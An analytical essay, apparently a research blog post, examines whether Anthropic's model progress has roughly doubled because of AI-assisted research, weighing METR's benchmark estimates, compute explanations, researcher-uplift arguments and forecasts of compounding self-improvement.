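Saturation causes problems for both. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and *a* = 0.1, raising a model's capability from 150 to 160 increases its score from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 180 to 190 increases the score only from 95% to 98%. Near the top, a few faulty questions can therefore change a model's position on the index substantially. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

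Individual scores are uncertain even in the middle of the range. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. The June version's score of 130.0 is inside that interval, so estimating a pace requires scores from many models over a long period.

To look for a change of pace, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its scores over time, one on each side of a breakpoint. If the lines meet at the breakpoint *k*, they can be written as

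index = *m* + *b*·*t* + *c*·max(0, *t* − *k*)

The pace is *b* before the breakpoint and *b* + *c* after it, so the acceleration is (*b* + *c*)/*b*.

The answer can depend heavily on where the break goes and what counts as the earlier pace. Suppose a developer's best model scores 100 in October 2023, 112 in October 2024, 120 in October 2025 and 140 in October 2026, with steady progress between those dates. For simplicity, the table uses only the end points of each period instead of fitting lines.

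| Breakpoint and comparison | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, against both earlier years | 10 | 20 | 2.0x |
| October 2025, against only the year before | 8 | 20 | 2.5x |
| October 2025, against the fastest earlier year | 12 | 20 | 1.7x |
| April 2025, against everything before it | 10.7 | 16 | 1.5x |

The third row is closest to Anthropic's policy, which refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was slow for Anthropic, as METR admits it may have been, the company could double its recent pace without meeting the policy's first condition.

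Mowshowitz describes the public models as compatible with a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. A developer that used to gain ten points a year would gain another five in the six months after such a jump, or ten if its pace had doubled. Outsiders can't tell which has happened until the next release, but METR could see the unreleased models in between. It dated each of these by the day most employees could use it. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

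These models were not far ahead of the public ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts an unreleased model from the summer 1.5 index points ahead, or about a month of progress.

### METR's estimates

METR's figures for how much faster Anthropic is improving its models vary with the method.

| Method | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x (95% confidence interval) |
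| Other ways of analysing AECI | – | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x | – |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x | 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a year of work brings almost two years' worth of progress. METR likewise said that Anthropic seemed to have advanced as far on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

The confidence interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The second row shows the results when METR changes its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. This assumption affects how far apart the index places the top models, and so how steep the recent line is. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks can't rule out an acceleration as small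 as 1.1x.

METR had other reasons for settling on about two, but they are mostly behind the redactions. Its team was not unanimous.

The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. In tests that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later, models were weakest on open-ended research tasks, though they were improving at some of them.

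### Did AI cause it?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of how much was due to AI. In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

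More computing power is the obvious alternative explanation for faster progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates have usually been too high. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

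These figures cover training runs, but a company also needs computing power for experiments. Denain and Wu explain that before the final run, developers use compute to try out ideas at various scales, generate data and train models they never release. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues from this that AI deserves less than half the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

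software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same compute, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold (2^(1/0.55)) to double the pace. If compute for experiments rises in step with labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44% for AI's direct help to researchers, close to Tadepalli's conclusion. AI's labour alone would then have sped up research by only about 1.4x (2^0.44).

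METR and Tadepalli could both be right. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the faster researchers. But Anthropic's policy separates AI automation from faster growth in compute, so Tadepalli's division is the relevant one for the policy. Compute for experiments was already growing before 2025, so only faster growth than before can explain an acceleration.

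A single large model could have produced the jump in the public scores. When Mythos appeared, Todd considered four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*: a fluke, a one-off increase in compute, a gain limited to agentic skills, and help from AI. The first two are now less likely because later unreleased models kept up the faster pace. Mythos itself may still have been unusually large, since Kaplan said only that "most" models were under 10²⁶ operations.

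**Tuning to benchmarks** could distort the comparison in either direction. METR's estimate fell to 1.4x when it included other developers' models, and METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including those competitors makes the comparison worse.

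I think a late start on reasoning models is the most troublesome alternative explanation, because it fits the timing well. Companies use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were on the rise. It also found that scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models.

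*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts begun in 2024, pointed out that the earlier acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled and then held steady. Nobody thought AI agents had caused OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So Anthropic's acceleration might simply come from the same change in training methods, made a year or so later.

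This would also help explain METR's 1.4x figure. Including other developers' models puts the 2024 acceleration in the earlier period, which makes that period's pace faster and the increase smaller.

METR's own account allows for something like this, because it gives other causes a large role at the start. For that account to be right, AI must then have become the main cause while the pace stayed about the same. This could have happened if help from better agents replaced the easy gains from a new training method as those ran out. But Anthropic redacted the evidence that it did, and the public scores also fit nostalgebraist's explanation.

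### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra's argument for this has three steps.

First, progress comes from both training compute and better methods, and AI speeds up only the improvement in methods. Suppose that in an ordinary year, a company trains its models with three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, which together equal a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. Training compute still grows only threefold, so methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of improvement in one. If methods ordinarily became nine times as efficient each year, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. Kaplan's statement that methods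 have dominated suggests a lower factor. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a factor of two to three.

Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute doesn't grow any faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.

Third, progress uses up the easy ideas. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold the faster pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about tenfold. She means that it is as if everyone at Anthropic got ten days for each day that passed outside, for thinking and meetings as well as coding, not that each researcher now has the output of a team of ten.

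In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions on how much the company's best internal model sped them up, and the average was about 12 times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and people in earlier studies have overestimated their own speed.

Kwa's figure is much lower than Cotra's ten. In July he guessed that AI would double the pace of Anthropic's overall research and development once it made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which matches the result of Greenblatt's formula with compute held fixed. Most of the difference between Kwa's and Cotra's figures comes from her first and third steps. If compute for experiments has also grown faster, a productivity gain of less than 3.5 times would be enough.

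Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. In April he also asked for the considered views of people such as Kaplan, with precise definitions, instead of a loosely worded survey (Redwood Research published the request). METR's assessment partly meets this request, but the people who run Anthropic's research still haven't published a detailed estimate of the speed-up.

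### A faster pace and a compounding one

A company that has doubled its pace of research will make more progress in a year than it used to, but its pace won't necessarily keep rising. That happens only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

Suppose each new generation of AI speeds up research by a factor of *f*, while the research needed for the next generation grows by a factor of *h*. The next generation then takes *h*/*f* times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *f* is larger than *h*, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if *f* is smaller, even though AI is still helping. In July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on whether such feedback could sustain itself.

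Suppose AI has just cut the time for a new generation from 12 months to six. The table shows what could happen next, in months per generation.

| Generation | Steady (*f* = 1.2, *h* = 1.2) | Compounding (*f* = 1.5, *h* = 1.2) | Compounding, with a fixed three-month training run | Fading (*f* = 1.2, *h* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
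| 4 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Total | 30.0 | 20.2 | 25.1 | 49.2 |

If the second column continued forever, it would fit an unlimited number of generations into 30 months, so there must be some limit. In the third column, three of the first six months go to a training run that research cannot shorten. The feedback is as strong as before, but each generation takes at least three months.

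All four cases look the same in the first generation, and METR has only about a year of data after the change. Fitting a straight line to that year can't show compounding, which would appear as a curve.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Researchers at Anthropic also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR examined each one or how soon any of them might slow progress.

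### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra's reading is reasonable for the second condition. METR thinks AI is the main cause, and even Tadepalli gives it a large share, so AI is at least a plausible cause. The first condition is a much closer call. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9x, its overall judgment is about 2x, and a comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier period could give a lower number. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic *expects*, so the condition is easier to meet if the company believes its pace is still rising. On the public evidence, I think the odds are roughly even that the pace has doubled in the sense the policy requires. METR and Anthropic have seen more evidence, and both put the company at or near the threshold.

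Cotra argues that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves, and that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. These forecasts don't all describe the same event, and Todd's is the slowest.

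People who expect bottlenecks mostly point to compute and data. In Tadepalli's model, extra researchers become less and less useful unless the computing power for experiments grows too. If labour rises tenfold and compute stays fixed, software progress becomes 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55), and labour must rise tenfold again to multiply the speed by another 3.5. Epoch AI adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, or from a few methods that help only at larger scale. If so, AI could produce new ideas very quickly, but researchers would still have to wait for bigger training runs to benefit from them.

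This disagreement is about *f* and *h*, and we can't infer either from a doubled pace. Cotra is right to say "if". Her estimate of a tenfold uplift assumes that ideas are getting harder to find and that AI has to help more each month just to keep the pace from falling, which is a reason to doubt rapid compounding. For her extrapolation to hold, AI's help would have to grow faster than that for another year, with no delay from experiments, training runs or a decision by Anthropic to slow down.
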